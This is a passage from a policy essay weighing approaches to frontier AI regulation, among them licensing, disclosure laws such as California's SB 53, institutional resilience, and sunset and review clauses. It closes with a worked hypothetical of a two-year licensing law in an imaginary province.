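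Others would introduce licensing straight away. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes turning the AI Security Institute into a statutory regulator that licenses developers above certain levels of computing power and general ability. *New rules?* (Smakman and Davies, 2024) draws lessons for AI from other heavily regulated industries. According to Gilbert + Tobin, its first lesson is that regulation needs well-funded independent institutions with adequate legal powers. The worked example below, on Britain's fertility regulator, shows why those powers matter as much as the licence.

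### Starting with disclosure

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". Legislators who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, and those who delay may leave people exposed to serious harm. This is close to Collingridge's dilemma, but the paper also proposes a way out, which is to make the first law produce the evidence for the second. Under California's SB 53, companies design their own precautions and publish them, and the state gets the means to check.

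Mandated transparency has support from people who disagree about much else. The American Enterprise Institute is generally sceptical of regulation, but its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. New York and Illinois have followed California, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* sees an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. The idea came partly from history. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, used past technologies to argue for transparency and independent scrutiny. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the group's leaders, also helped to write *Trust but Verify*, so that document is partly an assessment of an idea he helped to promote.

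R Street's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns that detailed disclosure reports could reveal trade secrets or security weaknesses and would be expensive to produce. On the other hand, the law may ask too little, since Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* points out that it mostly codifies what big companies already claim to do. Still, once a claim becomes a legal duty, a company can no longer drop it quietly.

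The more serious weakness of disclosure laws is that information changes behaviour only when somebody can act on it. GM labels let shoppers choose between products. A report that a model can break into company networks gives the public no such choice, so its value depends on whether a legislature or regulator uses it. Disclosure is therefore a good first law, but it is not enough on its own.

### Resilience

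Other researchers doubt that controlling models can be enough, even if laws come early. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They say the most neglected defence is resilience, meaning the ability of hospitals, banks, power companies and other institutions to withstand and recover from harm. They consider AI transformative but expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects, as two of them argued in 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*.

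This position fits the history of public opinion better than its advocates say. A government can pay to protect water systems without asking voters what they think of AI or deciding which models are dangerous. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) finds that AI is spreading through American critical infrastructure faster than operators can guard against its risks, so such protection is needed.

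Yet the bottleneck that Kapoor and colleagues describe applies to defence too. If institutions adapt slowly, they will also be slow to replace old software and train staff, while attackers can act without a committee's approval. Voters also rarely reward politicians for resilience, just as they rarely reward them for safety rules. Kapoor and colleagues could answer that they favour a broad portfolio of defences and accept that slowing change can give institutions more time. On that reading, their argument is about where money and attention should go, and it would not conflict with a modest licensing law.

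### Three objections to early law

The first objection is that rules are hard to change once they are in place. Europe took 36 years to revise its choice to regulate GM crops by how they are made. Britain's embryo law has aged better, but the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Regulate to innovate* says that new embryo science is now testing the law's credibility. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) raises this concern about the EU's AI Act, which puts special duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The act suits a world in which a few companies make progress by training ever larger models. If progress comes from elsewhere, many more companies may produce frontier models, and regulators will be watching the wrong ones. The paper still welcomes the act and accepts that rules have to be specific to mean anything.

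Early law may also favour large firms. A company with hundreds of lawyers can pay for an audit that would put a start-up out of business, and Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 will not reassure people who suspect that such laws favour large firms. The usual remedy is to exempt smaller developers. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026, which Franklin sponsors with Jay Obernolte, would vary developers' duties by size.

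That remedy makes the lock-in problem worse. If small companies become able to build dangerous models, a law that exempts them will miss the change that critics of early law predict. Legislators can't fully satisfy both objections, but a rule based on tests of what a model can do would probably handle the trade-off better than one based on a company's size.

The last objection to early law is that it regulates the wrong thing. In 2006 dozens of Germans complained of breathing problems after using a bathroom cleaner called Magic Nano, and activists demanded a worldwide moratorium on nanotechnology. The German government then announced that the product contained no nanotechnology. Marchant and colleagues use this case to show how easily people can be alarmed by a label. A legislature acting quickly could have banned the wrong ingredient.

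The danger with frontier AI is that a law will define what it covers badly. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) explains that a law can be under-inclusive, missing systems that pose significant risks, or over-inclusive, covering harmless ones. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that thresholds for models go out of date because the frontier keeps moving, and proposes regulating the firms that build them, including the models they use only internally. This covers more of the risk but leaves open how to decide which firms to regulate, which again raises the problem of setting a threshold.

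### Expiry and review clauses

All three objections are weaker against a law that expires or must be reconsidered. Marchant and colleagues recommended this for nanotechnology in 2009, through either a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, or compulsory independent reviews. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which uses the certification of aircraft software as its model, recommends that a rule also lapse or go back for review when a stated event occurs, and that it name the person responsible for starting the review. The paper finds no current AI instrument that does all this, and says such documents are treated as permanently valid by default.

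Utah is a partial exception. Its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, which requires some licensed professionals to tell clients when they are dealing with generative AI, took effect on 1 May 2024 and was due to expire on 7 May 2025. Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025) moved the expiry date to July 2027, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check* reports that a companion bill amended the act's duties. The original expiry date did prompt a second look, but after less than a year of experience, which is very little to judge the act by.

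A ban on rules can have an expiry date, just as the rules can. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a federal draft that would have overridden state laws for three years. A temporary override is easier to accept than a permanent one, though a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Gentler methods can also leave room for change. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) notes that the EU's AI Act is hard to amend as a whole, but officials can update certain provisions, and the Act relies on outside standards and a code of practice that can change separately. LawAI, a legal research institute, uses the phrase "radical optionality" for policies that keep choices open while the path of AI is uncertain.

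The best argument against sunset clauses is that they favor a law's opponents, who only have to prevent a vote on renewal, and in most legislatures it is easier to block something than to pass it. If renewal were as hard as passing a new law, Gilens and Page's figures imply that a rule four in five people wanted would lapse more often than not. Renewal is probably easier, because firms have already paid to comply and a regulator exists to defend its work, but lapsing is still a real risk for a subject that few voters rank highly.

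A pause also needs a way to end. *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (Herzog and Parson, 2016) classifies twelve historical moratoria, including those on recombinant DNA and GM crops, by whether they manage a risk, mark a conflict of principle, or help parties bargain. The type affects how a pause can end. New evidence can end a pause on a hazard, as it helped to do with recombinant DNA, but no experiment will settle a disagreement about the moral status of an embryo. Most of eighteen proposals for a moratorium on climate engineering (deliberate large-scale changes to the climate) did not state what benefit the pause would bring. Proposals to stop developing superintelligence should at least state which of these purposes they serve.

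### A licence with a two-year expiry

Suppose that from January 2028, Northland, the imaginary province with the numbered drones, requires a licence for any AI model trained with more than a set amount of computing. The law expires in December 2029 unless the legislature renews it.

Two years leaves less time for a review than it seems to. If the legislature needs six months to debate renewal, the review must report by June 2029, and its evidence will run only to about March. By December that evidence will be nine months old, which is longer than the interval between the UK institute's two hacking tests. The law should therefore not rely on the date alone, but also require an immediate review if any model passes a specified test, such as taking over a defended network without help.

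The review should first ask whether the licence covers the right models. Suppose 12 models needed licences, and independent testers found ten models on the market that could do something on the law's list of dangers, but only four models were in both groups. The law would be under-inclusive, because it missed six of the ten dangerous models, and over-inclusive, because eight of its 12 licences went to harmless ones. The computing threshold would then have to be dropped.

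Another measure is how long a licence delays the spread of a dangerous ability. If models that anyone can download catch up 18 months after a licensed one, the law has given defenders 18 months to repair their systems. If they catch up in two months, Kapoor and colleagues have the better argument and Northland should spend more on resilience. The regulator should also count how many applications led a company to change a model before release, since a licence that never leads to changes only costs companies money.

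Public opinion answers different questions. Northland's pollsters interview the same people before the bill is in the news and again in March 2029:

| Measure | Before | March 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Would keep licences even if they delay new models | 58% | 56% |
| No opinion on that question | 22% | 20% |
| Preferred strictness of AI rules, 0 to 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Share wanting stricter rules minus share wanting looser ones | 30 points | 12 points |
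| Can say what the licence is for | – | 31% |

The 18-point fall in demand for stricter rules is a thermostatic response, because the strictness people prefer has not changed. The first row matters most for renewal because it includes the cost. Even so, a majority for keeping a rule can't show that the licence works, because it may only reflect people's tendency to accept whatever exists, as with Stockholm's tolls.

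Here the legislature should renew the law and replace the threshold. Legislators should use tests to judge whether a model is dangerous, and polls to judge how much delay people will accept in exchange for safety. If the tests had favoured the licence but most people had turned against it, legislators would have to decide whether to keep it, and they should do so openly rather than let the expiry date pass. So if nobody acts, the law should fall back to disclosure duties instead of lapsing entirely.

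None of this works unless the regulator can get the evidence. HFEA's *The regulation of scientific developments* (2022) describes a two-year window in which clinics use newly approved processes while the regulator gathers results. The 1990 Act does not explicitly give the regulator power to demand those results or set standards for them, so the window can be extended while clinics keep using the process and the regulator knows little about the outcomes. The Act also has no explicit option between authorising a process and refusing it. Northland's law should make test results a condition of every licence and allow a limited release, for example to a few hundred vetted customers. It should also set the measures and pass marks in 2028, before either side knows which of them will help its case.
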